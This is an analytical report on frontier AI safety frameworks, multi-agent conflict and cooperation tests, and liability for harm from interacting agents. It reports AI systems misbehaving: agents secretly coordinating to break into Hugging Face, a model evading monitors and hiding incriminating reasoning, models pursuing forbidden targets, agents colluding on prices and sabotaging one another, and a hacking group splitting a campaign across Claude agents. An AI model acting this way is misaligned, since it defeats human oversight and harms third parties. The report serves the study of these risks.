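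According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It therefore moved work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, strengthened the protection of the weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

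OpenAI then spent more than three weeks gathering evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Since some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts also had it target a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a certain file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

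OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover both malicious users and Astra itself acting without permission. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It added monitors that can interrupt a task to guard against unauthorised action by the model. Axios noted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that these monitors could also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

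The threshold caused only part of the delay. OpenAI's two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part, and the company restarted its largest paused run on 28 August. OpenAI also did not stop all work on Astra. It said in August that some training and evaluation continued under the stricter controls while many other jobs waited. Whether that satisfied the rule to halt depends on whether those controls met a Critical standard, which the framework had never defined. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it expected to update it before any model reached that level. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called even the lower High standard "super vague". OpenAI had therefore set the threshold more than a year ahead but worked out much of the required response in August.

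Although a capability result triggered the requirements, OpenAI relied partly on evidence of propensity, or what a model tends to do, to show it had met them. To show that Astra would not act without permission, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks with tempting but forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

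OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged that the safeguards together reduced the risk enough. It still took the propensity test into account, despite doubts about how far the results generalise.

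### Could a cooperation score trigger a safeguard?

A test can trigger a safeguard in this way only if a higher score means more danger and the result holds outside the test. The developer must also be able to say beforehand what score is too high, and have a safeguard it can apply without anyone else's agreement. Astra's cyber results met these conditions fairly well, but cooperation scores meet none of them easily.

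A model that gets better at breaking into computers becomes more dangerous in the wrong hands, but a more cooperative model may be safer or more dangerous. In the information-sharing game that Yadav and colleagues designed, agents score highly if they answer every request. By that standard, OpenAI's agents cooperated very well during the Hugging Face break-in, when they shared attack methods on a message board and other agents used them. Anderson found no evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop the attack. A truce between agents can also be bad for their users. In the contests that Anthropic observed, the losing agents settled the dispute by giving up what their users had asked them to do.

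Testers could avoid most of this difficulty by counting only how often an agent sabotages another owner's work without authorisation, which is almost always bad. But a security agent sometimes has to shut down other programs, and one that never did so might fail to stop an intruder. Testers would still have to judge whether each act was justified.

Results also change with the rules of the game. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games in which agents could go to war. Each of four models played 20 games under each of four sets of rules.

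| Rules | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Basic game | 65% |
| More players | 81.3% |
| Agents can communicate | 42.5% |
| Agents know the game lasts exactly 10 periods | 100% |

The rules had broadly the same effects on all four models, and game theory predicts these effects. In a final period there is no future cooperation to protect, so agents have one less reason for restraint, and those that foresee this have less reason for restraint earlier too. Because the war rate depends on the rules, there is no single rate that a developer could put in a policy. The worst-case rate would not help much either, because every model went to war every time under the fixed ending, so it would not distinguish a belligerent model from a restrained one.

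Results on cyber tests also depend on conditions, especially the tools a model has. But for these tests the developer can reasonably use the best result, since an attacker would look for the most favourable conditions. In an accidental dispute between two companies' agents, nobody chooses the conditions to make the outcome as bad as possible.

OpenAI could apply all its safeguards for Astra to its own model, staff and customers. But in the war games, the safeguard that helped was a communication channel, which the designer of the environment has to provide. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also studied a protocol, CoordX, for enforcing rules between agents. They used only xAI's Grok models, reasoning that success with them would be more significant than success with well-behaved agents. Whoever runs the shared platform controls such a protocol, so a model developer cannot promise that it will be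 in place.

OpenAI already monitors for destructive behaviour and unauthorised access, which might catch an agent that deletes a competitor's files. A developer could also train its agents to back down, but an agent that always backs down may lose disputes to agents from other companies, and customers would notice. Monitoring therefore seems more promising. If it is cheap, Karnofsky's criterion suggests that developers should use it without waiting for a threshold, so conflict would not need one.

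### Two failures in 120 runs

A few working attacks were enough to show that Astra could break into a hardened browser, so OpenAI did not need to estimate how often it could do so. A limit on conflict, however, would usually have to be a rate, which even a good experiment can leave very uncertain.

Anthropic's test of three programming agents with conflicting instructions is one of the larger experiments of its kind. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 episodes ended in a truce, so about two did not, an observed failure rate of 1.7 per cent. To see which true rates are compatible with this result, suppose each episode independently fails with probability p. The chance of at most two failures is then

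(1 − p)^120 + 120p(1 − p)^119 + 7,140p²(1 − p)^118

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two failures, and 7,140 is the number of ways to pick two episodes out of 120. At p = 0.059 the terms are about 0.0007, 0.0051 and 0.0190, which add up to 0.025. If the true rate were above 5.9 per cent, two or fewer failures would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time. A similar calculation for two or more failures gives a lower limit of 0.2 per cent, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 6 per cent.

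Now suppose that agents run into each other like this 100,000 times a year.

| True failure rate | Encounters a year without a truce |
|---|---|
| 0.2% (lower end) | 200 |
| 1.7% (observed) | 1,700 |
| 5.9% (upper end) | 5,900 |

The upper figure is about 30 times the lower one. A developer with a limit of 1 per cent could not tell whether Mythos 5 was over it. Even if all 120 episodes had ended in a truce, the upper end of the interval would have been 3 per cent. Bringing it below 1 per cent would take about 370 episodes without a failure, and below 0.1 per cent about 3,700. Many studies are much smaller. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran each of their conditions three to five times, and five runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 52 per cent.

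A developer with enough computing power could run thousands of episodes. That would give a precise failure rate for this one dispute, under these instructions, among three copies of the same model, but it would not show what rate to tolerate. If each failed truce wastes a programmer's afternoon, 5,900 a year are a nuisance, but if the agents look after hospital networks, even 200 could be too many. The acceptable rate also depends on the number of encounters, and Anthropic thinks dealings between agents could eventually outnumber those involving people. At ten million encounters a year, even the lower end of the interval means 20,000 failures, so a limit that seemed strict when the developer wrote it could soon allow too many.

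Limits for dangerous capabilities involve judgement too. Karnofsky offered the 10 per cent figure for weapons only as an illustration, and OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests but treats them only as indications. Its internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

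A conflict threshold could also be a description. For example, a model might meet it by sabotaging someone else's agents under ordinary instructions. Every model in Anthropic's experiment retaliated against the other agents, so this rule could apply to all of them at once, and whoever wrote it would have to say what happens next. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same problem with a trigger for deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have already met the condition, or nearly so, and that companies should pause development because nobody knows which safeguards are appropriate. A company is unlikely to agree to a pause over a fight between agents about a programming language.

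### OpenAI's five criteria applied to conflict

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework. In 2025, OpenAI used these criteria to sort its existing risk categories and dropped persuasion. Conflict between agents is hard to fit to the criteria, partly because of how they are worded.

The "plausible" criterion requires "a causal pathway for a severe harm in the capability area". The dispute between two companies' security agents provides one if it disables a system that banks depend on, and the definition does not require the pathway to be likely. The best objection is that the harm would result from a lack of restraint, which is not a capability. An advocate could reply that the relevant capability is disabling other agents faster than people can intervene.

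OpenAI counts a risk as "measurable" only if it can build or adopt evaluations of "capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm". Conflict probably meets this criterion least well, because researchers have so far measured rates of behaviour, which change with the rules of the game, rather than capabilities. But preventing conflict depends partly on ability. A tester could push a model to do its best at recognising that another agent isn't hostile, or at proposing a settlement that both sides can check. If the model failed even then, its developer would have reason to worry about any dispute it entered. A pass would show much less, since OpenAI's o3 could play Yadav and colleagues' game almost perfectly and still withheld information.

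Military conflict could clearly be "severe" in OpenAI's sense, but commercial disputes cause far less than hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, caused $10 billion in damage. To be severe, a conflict between security agents would have to do many times as much damage without anyone intending it.

Wars, outages and cartels all existed before 2021, so it is harder to call conflict "net new". But the definition also covers outcomes that are new only in their scale, their cost or the "threat actor" responsible. Thousands of simultaneous disputes, each moving too fast for staff to follow, might qualify on scale. The term "threat actor" does not fit such disputes well, because neither company is trying to cause harm.

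Finally, the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", and a nuclear exchange would be both. Most economic conflict would not meet this criterion because the losses build up slowly and the owners can step in, as with the purchasing agents that outbid each other.

Some kind of conflict could meet each criterion, but a single threat model has to meet all five. A military crisis best meets the criteria for severity and speed, but researchers can study it only through imaginary wars. They can measure programming disputes much more realistically, but those disputes do little damage. The dispute between security agents falls between these two and is perhaps the best candidate, though it is still doubtful whether researchers can measure it well enough and whether it is severe enough.

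Cooperation would be easier to add to the research categories, a lower tier that OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced. Two of these categories, on undermining safeguards and on deliberately underperforming in tests, already include propensity. Under the first, if a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would work despite any tendency the model has to undermine them. A similar rule for conflict could require developers to show how a model with dangerous cyber skills behaves when it meets other agents. The cyber threshold would trigger this requirement, so nobody would have to set an acceptable rate of conflict.

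### Anthropic's move towards argued reports

Anthropic, which published the first framework, now relies less on the if-then form. Its earlier policies set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and implied that the company would pause if it could not meet them. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, replaced much of this, and Anthropic has revised it four times since, most recently as version 3.4 in July. The current policy still has thresholds, but it separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards are now only recommendations to the industry. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish risk reports every three to six months that explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

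Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's main justification was that if it paused alone, less careful competitors would take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky, who had explained the if-then form in 2024, led the work on the new version.

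Thresholds have also proved hard to define. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often. It split its threshold for automated AI research in two in March 2025, replaced both parts with a single threshold in February 2026, and adjusted that in April and July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also came to see fixed lists of safeguards for future models as "overly rigid". So the complaint that nobody knows where to put a conflict threshold also applies to at least one risk that developers already take very seriously. Not all companies have drawn Anthropic's conclusion. Google DeepMind (2025) amended the announcement of its framework in April 2026 to say that it was adding a new type of capability level in some domains.

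Evidence about propensity fits more easily into a reasoned report than into a fixed threshold. Anthropic's reports must cover models' behaviour as well as their capabilities. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, starts with a threat model, then covers experience with earlier models, how Anthropic monitored training, and relevant abilities such as keeping secrets. In an argument like this, two failures in 120 episodes could be useful evidence despite the wide interval. Anthropic could combine them with records of disputes among agents in real use and tests of whether its monitors catch sabotage, without first setting a maximum acceptable failure rate, such as 1 per cent.

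Conflict would still have to become one of the risks that the reports assess. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its threat model for misaligned AI concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and a fight over a programming language does not do that. Conflict is most likely to be added to the reports because of Anthropic's own research. The policy singles out AI systems that could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence companies use to judge whether those successors are safe. If teams of agents do that work, there would be good reason for a report on sabotage to cover whether they collude or wreck each other's results.

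A risk report also commits Anthropic to less than an if-then rule does. A bad enough result requires a response under the rule, but in a report Anthropic can describe the result, explain why it considers the overall risk acceptable, and continue. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. Williams and Freund say Anthropic will in the meantime be "grading its own homework", though on balance they came to view the changes fairly favourably.

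In the policy, Anthropic does promise a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs about the same, but only for risks it already prioritises. If OpenAI began stopping its agents whenever they sabotaged another company's agents, the policy would not require Anthropic to do the same.

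## Attributing harm when several AI systems interact

When a person uses a model to plan an attack, investigators can often read the conversation and see which company's model helped. But each company can blame the others if agents from several companies together push up a price or knock out a shared system. This might explain what developers test for, since a developer has a strong reason to test for a harm that people would trace to its own model and a weaker one if the blame would be spread among several companies. No developer has given this reason, so the argument depends on how responsibility works when several parties contribute to one loss.

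### Two agents, then three

In the earlier example of two security agents that mistake each other's defences for attacks, suppose the outage costs $90 million and happens only if both agents escalate. Under the but-for test, the usual legal test of causation, an act caused a loss if the loss would not have occurred without it. If company A's agent had held back, there would have been no outage, so A's agent caused the whole $90 million. The same is true of company B's agent. The harm is easy to trace, and both companies are fully responsible for it.

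In a variant with a third company, any two escalating agents are enough to cause the outage, and all three escalate. The other two would have caused it without A's agent, so A's agent is not a but-for cause. The same is true of B's and C's agents, so under this test nobody caused the $90 million loss.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss a legal version of this problem from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the top of a mountain, and it rolls over the edge, though any two of them would have been enough to move it. Ferey and Dehez recommend dividing such a loss with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Applied to the agents, the rule assigns each one the loss that its own step would add if they escalated one at a time, averaged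 over every possible order.

With two agents, the second to escalate adds the whole $90 million loss. Each agent is second in half the possible orders, so each agent's share is $45 million. With three agents, the second to escalate still adds the whole loss, and the third adds nothing. Each agent is second in two of the six possible orders, so each agent's share is a third of the loss, or $30 million.

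| Case | Loss traced to each escalating agent by the but-for test | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, both needed | $90 million | $45 million |
| Three agents, any two enough, all escalate | $0 | $30 million |
| Three agents, any two enough, one holds back | $90 million | $45 million |

As the last row shows, the but-for test gives an odd result if A's agent holds back. B and C each go from causing none of the loss to causing all of it, though neither behaves differently.

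Suppose a developer can spend $10 million to test its agent and train it to hold back, and that doing so frees it from liability. In the two-agent case, a developer facing the full $90 million should pay for the test if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other agent will escalate (10 ÷ 90). If the two companies would split the loss, the threshold is 22 per cent (10 ÷ 45). In the three-agent case, a developer that expects both of the others to escalate owes nothing under the but-for test whether or not it tests its agent, so it saves its $10 million. All three developers can reason this way. Under the Shapley division, testing becomes worthwhile again because each would owe $30 million for not testing.

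The problem also arises when the agents' contributions only partly overlap. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) gives the example of two firms on a river. Pollution from one firm kills 70 fish, and pollution from both kills 100. Staying clean costs each firm the value of 49 fish. Both should stay clean, since this costs the value of 98 fish in total and saves 100. But if both pollute, each owes only for the 30 deaths it adds, which is less than the cost of staying clean, so both keep polluting. If each expects the other to stay clean, it would owe 70 for polluting alone, so both stay clean. Either outcome can therefore last. A Shapley division would charge each polluter 50, just enough to make both stop.

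Lando and Schweizer assume that the firms act at the same time and pay only if they were careless, which may not be true of AI developers. Still, their example suggests that developers could fail to test how AI systems interact partly because they expect their competitors not to test it either.

American law also covers the three-agent case. Under the Restatement, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of acts sufficient for the harm. A's and B's agents together are enough to cause the harm, and B's alone would not be, so A's agent is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two agents. A court could therefore hold all three companies responsible if it could find out what each agent did.

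### Finding out what each agent did

Attributing harm can be hard even when the AI systems all operate inside one company. Reid and colleagues describe three ways it goes wrong. The records may be incomplete, or complete but so complicated that nobody can find the decisive step. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two problems, but in the third, investigators can attribute the harm only to the group.

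When the agents belong to different companies, each company holds its own part of the record, and the parts may not fit together. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent a lasting identifier that links it to an accountable owner. The companies would keep a shared log that nobody could alter unnoticed, and each would sign the entries about its own agents. Signing an entry stops a company from later offering a different version, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true. These measures suit a marketplace with common rules better than the open internet, where a company may not know whether it is dealing with an agent.

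Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, are more suspicious of the records because they are "produced by the suspects". They worry that agents could deliberately spread a harmful act among themselves so that no single agent was necessary, which they call attribution laundering. They propose recording agents' messages and actions at points the agents cannot bypass. After an incident, investigators would replay events with one agent removed at a time, and then with all of them removed.

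The index calculated from these replays starts with the reduction in the probability of harm from removing all the agents, subtracts the reductions from removing each agent alone, and divides the result by the first figure. In the two-agent outage, removing either agent prevents the harm, so the index is (1 − 2) ÷ 1 = −1. In the three-agent outage, removing any one agent prevents nothing, so the index is (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1. A score near 1 indicates that the combination caused the harm, which is more useful to a court than a finding that no agent caused it. But the replays require the model versions, settings and tool responses from the time of the incident, and companies would have to agree to preserve them.

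Victims in Europe have little legal help in proving what caused the harm. Sardianos and colleagues note that the European Union withdrew a proposal that would have let courts presume causation unless the defendant disproved it. If claimants can't get the records they need to prove causation, a developer may expect to escape liability even when the harm would plainly not have happened without its agent.

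### Proposals for sharing liability

The most common proposal is joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any one responsible party. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes it as the rule courts resort to when they cannot separate the causes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) proposes it for cases where two or more parties carelessly deployed or used a generative AI system and together caused a harm that cannot be divided among them. Nevada and Oregon, which usually make each party pay only its own share, keep joint liability for some environmental harms.

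Joint liability would give a wealthy developer a strong reason to test, because a victim would probably sue it before suing a small customer. But as Lando and Schweizer explain, the rule only settles how parties who caused a loss share it. If a court used the but-for test in the three-agent case, it would find no party responsible, so joint liability has to come with a broader test of causation.

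*Governing AI Agents* (2025) recommends giving less weight to culpability and asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In a dispute between agents, this approach would weigh against developers, because a developer can train its model not to sabotage other people's programs, while a customer can do little except write careful instructions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) takes company law as a model, which often holds a firm liable as a single entity without working out which employee was at fault. But unlike a firm, a group of agents that happened to meet in a marketplace has no owner or bank account.

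Some harms would fall outside all of these proposals. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that agents can collude without anyone intending it, and that a chain of failures can pass through agents that all work as specified. In that case, a victim who sues over a defective product has no defect to show. Other harms are visible only in statistics about a whole population of agents, so no individual case can support a claim. Price-fixing without communication, which Anthropic's agents achieved in its pricing game, is close to this kind of harm.

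Developers can be to blame without being legally liable, and blame may also influence what they do. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, consider 100 fishermen whose lake will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish and so believes that his own restraint would not save the lake. Judged individually, each is almost blameless. Friedenberg and Halpern instead base the group's blame on how hard it would have been to coordinate. The group deserves little blame if the fishermen had no common language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on a limit. The group's blame is then divided among the fishermen using the Shapley value. The leading AI developers are few and already have an industry body, so by this standard they could not excuse themselves by saying that one developer's testing would have achieved nothing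 by itself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, many AI agents caused harm together and one company accepted responsibility. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products began looking elsewhere for the answers to a difficult cybersecurity test they were taking. They were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave each other messages. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems.

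Some agents dropped their doubts when another agent told them to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

Because the agents shared their methods, the break-in might well have succeeded even if any one of them had been absent. Perhaps none was to blame under a but-for test applied to each agent individually. This made no practical difference, because OpenAI had built the models, set the task and run the computers.

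OpenAI did not immediately link the intrusion to its own agents. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the messages meant. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI made the link on 20 July and announced it the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

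A harm that arose from interaction between AI systems led OpenAI to change its safeguards quickly. By 18 August, it had tightened the isolation of its research systems, extended its monitoring and promised to revise its framework. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

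Clear responsibility was probably one reason for the speed. Others were that the victim was well known, the breach was embarrassing, and OpenAI was already worried about Astra's cyber abilities. One incident isn't enough to show how much each reason contributed.

### One developer or several?

The difficulty of attributing harm seems to depend more on the number of organisations involved than on the number of agents. If the number of agents mattered more, OpenAI should have found it hard to accept responsibility for the break-in. But an organisation can be involved by building a model or by running it, and in July OpenAI did both.

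| | One organisation runs all the agents | Several organisations run them |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's model | The Hugging Face break-in | Three customers' Claude agents fight over shared software |
| Several developers' models | A company combines agents from different suppliers | Two companies' security agents cause an outage |

OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, and found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. If a customer had set up the July test, OpenAI could have blamed the setup and the customer could have blamed the model, so responsibility can be unclear even when all the agents come from one developer.

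Anderson discusses two other recent incidents that also involved only one developer's models. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with copies in other test runs. In the other incident, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for different Claude agents. None of the three incidents shows how developers would respond if two companies' agents caused harm together.

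The attribution argument works best for that situation, in the bottom right of the table. It also fits the one kind of interaction that OpenAI's framework names, which is collusion between a model and its overseers. Such collusion would normally happen inside a single company. But the frameworks have no category for conflict in any of the four situations. If Anthropic set up a conflict between copies of Claude, the harm would be hard to attribute to anyone else, so difficulty of attribution cannot be the whole explanation.

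### Sharing responsibility with an attacker

The argument also has trouble explaining why developers test for misuse. A developer whose model helps a terrorist shares responsibility with the terrorist, so if shared responsibility deterred developers from testing, they should have avoided testing for biological weapons too. Tracing the cause of harm can be difficult even when there is only one model, because many companies may have helped build and supply it, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes.

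A defender of the argument can reply that the model's contribution can still be identified when an attacker is to blame. If the attacker could not have succeeded without the model, both were necessary, as both agents were in the two-agent outage. An uplift trial is a kind of but-for test, since it compares what people achieve with and without the model. The developer can run the trial on its own and withhold the model's help if the result is bad. The test in California's SB 53 is likewise only whether a developer's work would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe.

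This reply is a good defense of misuse testing, but it also supports testing for conflict between two agents. In a two-agent conflict, each developer's agent is also necessary for the outage, and either developer could prevent it by making its own agent hold back. The reply distinguishes misuse only from cases like the three-agent outage, where one developer's restraint has no effect.

Misuse can also have that structure. Suppose three companies' models could each give an attacker the same help. If one company withholds its model, the attacker uses another, so none of the three is a but-for cause of the harm. Developers could have cited this as a reason not to test. OpenAI's framework avoids the problem by using the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so a model can reach the threshold even when competing models are equally dangerous.

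## Whether cooperation tests are valid enough to act on

Developers may have left cooperation tests out of their frameworks because the tests were not valid enough. A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure and its results hold outside the test, and a company that promises to act on a result needs both. Many cooperation tests fall short of this, but so did many of the dangerous-capability tests that developers adopted. Poor validity therefore explains the omission only if cooperation tests were worse, or weak in a way that mattered more.

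### A survey of 32 papers

A student surveyed multi-agent evaluations for a college project and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. The student took the first 500 papers from a Google Scholar search, had OpenAI's o1 model pick out 85, and cut those to 29 by hand. Two more came from reference lists and one from a colleague, for a total of 32.

Of these, 26 measured miscoordination between agents with the same goal. About half covered conflict, mostly through economic games or party games. Only five covered collusion, and all five used party games such as Werewolf, in which secret teams try to deceive each other. A model that plays Werewolf well may have skills that collusion requires, such as keeping a secret. But the rules of Werewolf call for deception, so a high score is weak evidence that the model would collude without being asked.

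Most of the papers had no connection to the threat models in developers' frameworks. Three measured persuasion, one autonomy and one skill at AI research, while none concerned biological weapons or cyberattacks. None included a ready-to-use test for a dispute between two companies' security agents.

The counts are rough because one person did all the sorting, read the main text of only some papers, and checked o1's choices against a sample of 30. The latest dated reference is from April 2025, so the survey also doesn't cover newer work, such as Anthropic's pricing game, which tests collusion in a market.

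Some of the same weaknesses remain. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 evaluations of security in multi-agent systems, a narrower subject. Ten used deception games or negotiations, and 42 kept the same agents from start to finish, which would be unusual in an open marketplace. For 21 of the evaluations, a comparison with a single agent could have shown whether interaction made a failure worse, but only six of the 21 included one. In the other 15, an agent working alone might have failed in the same way.

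### The case against more prisoner's dilemmas

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's November 2025 essay on agent properties, Cecilia Elena Tilli argued that the games used to test cooperation are poor guides to behaviour. If she is right, covering more risks would not help much. The foundation wants more testing of cooperation, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of existing tests.

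Tilli made four criticisms. First, results from simple games generalise badly to complicated settings, while complicated games make it hard to tell whether an agent is cooperative or just good at reasoning. Second, the wording of a prompt can sway an agent even when the payoffs stay the same, and the classic games are probably in models' training data. Third, agents that are bad at pursuing goals may look cooperative by accident. Fourth, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Tilli would rather study the underlying properties of agents, such as whether they keep commitments.

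There is strong evidence that the way a prompt is written affects how often models cooperate. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, using four models. They told every agent that it was a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, but wrote this description as a paragraph for some pairs and as a bulleted list for others. With GPT-5.2, the agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the paragraph.

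| Model | Difference in cooperation between formats |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | About 1 point |

Cooperation changed less, mostly by under 10 points, when Ye and colleagues varied how they showed agents the history of the game. A tester could hardly have predicted that bullet points would matter so much more than the format of the history, or that they would matter for GPT-5.2 but not for DeepSeek V3.2.

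Models can also respond more to a game's wording than to the incentives it is meant to test. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents' cooperation held steady when the exact payoffs changed, but fell when the prompt stressed the players' differences instead of what they had in common. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that agents cooperate about 31 percentage points more when a prompt describes a game as sharing between friends than when it describes the same game as business. That figure is less secure because it is reconstructed from other studies' published results.

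### Stories and bare numbers

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the games more realistic. From a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks, they picked out the 604 that involved several parties whose choices affect one another, and had GPT-5.1 turn these into 1,535 short scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, while a rival country faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended deployment. This work partly answers the complaint that multi-agent tests have no connection to serious risks.

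In the scenarios with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, the 15 models cooperated an average of 47 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models cooperated about 9 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore report that its models cooperate about half the time or hardly ever, depending on which version it used.

Differences between studies can be just as large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 defected almost every time in CoopEval's one-off games, in which the researchers told them to maximise their own points. The same models cooperated 75 and 59 per cent of the time, respectively, in Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma stories.

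Chance alone does not explain why models answer differently when given equally reasonable versions of the same question. When Cobben and colleagues ran a sample of their scenarios five times on 13 models, a model gave its usual answer 92 per cent of the time.

The stories are arguably the better guide, since companies will use agents for tasks with a context, not for abstract games. But a model that recommends limiting weapons in a story has only picked one of two options, and hasn't had to keep to that choice over months of negotiation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) argues that games can reveal differences in cooperation that ordinary benchmarks miss, but acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether those differences carry over to natural-language dealings with real money at stake.

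### Cooperation by weak strategists

A model may cooperate because it hasn't reasoned far enough to find that defecting would score higher. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with versions of them or related models that reason at length before answering. Each model played 100 one-off prisoner's dilemmas.

| Ordinary model | Times it cooperated | Reasoning model | Times it cooperated |
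|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | DeepSeek R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | The same model with extended thinking | 96 |

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break its decision in a public goods game into 15 steps, and its cooperation fell from 96 to 33 per cent. If a developer had taken GPT-4o's original score as evidence of safety, that evidence could have stopped being valid as soon as the developer improved the model's reasoning. Claude's results show that this doesn't always happen, and all these models are now old.

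Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, varied the partner to examine why models cooperate. Each model played 30 rounds against a program that was either generous or exploitative. A good strategist should cooperate more with the generous one, and the three small reasoning models did, by 29 percentage points on average. Two small non-reasoning models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, cooperated about equally with both kinds of partner, and Llama even became more cooperative after its partner betrayed it. Jung and colleagues call this "passive compliance". A simple cooperation score would reward it, although a customer whose agent behaved this way would lose money to anyone who noticed.

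Defection can be a strategic mistake too. One of the reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, often worked out its best move as if each round were the last. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average, while defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. This is correct for a single round but ignores how the partner will respond in later ones. When the researchers reminded the model that the best move in one round may not produce the highest total, the gap between its cooperation with generous and exploitative partners grew from 53 to 80 points. A tester who saw only the original defections could have concluded that the model was hostile, when it was failing to account for later rounds.

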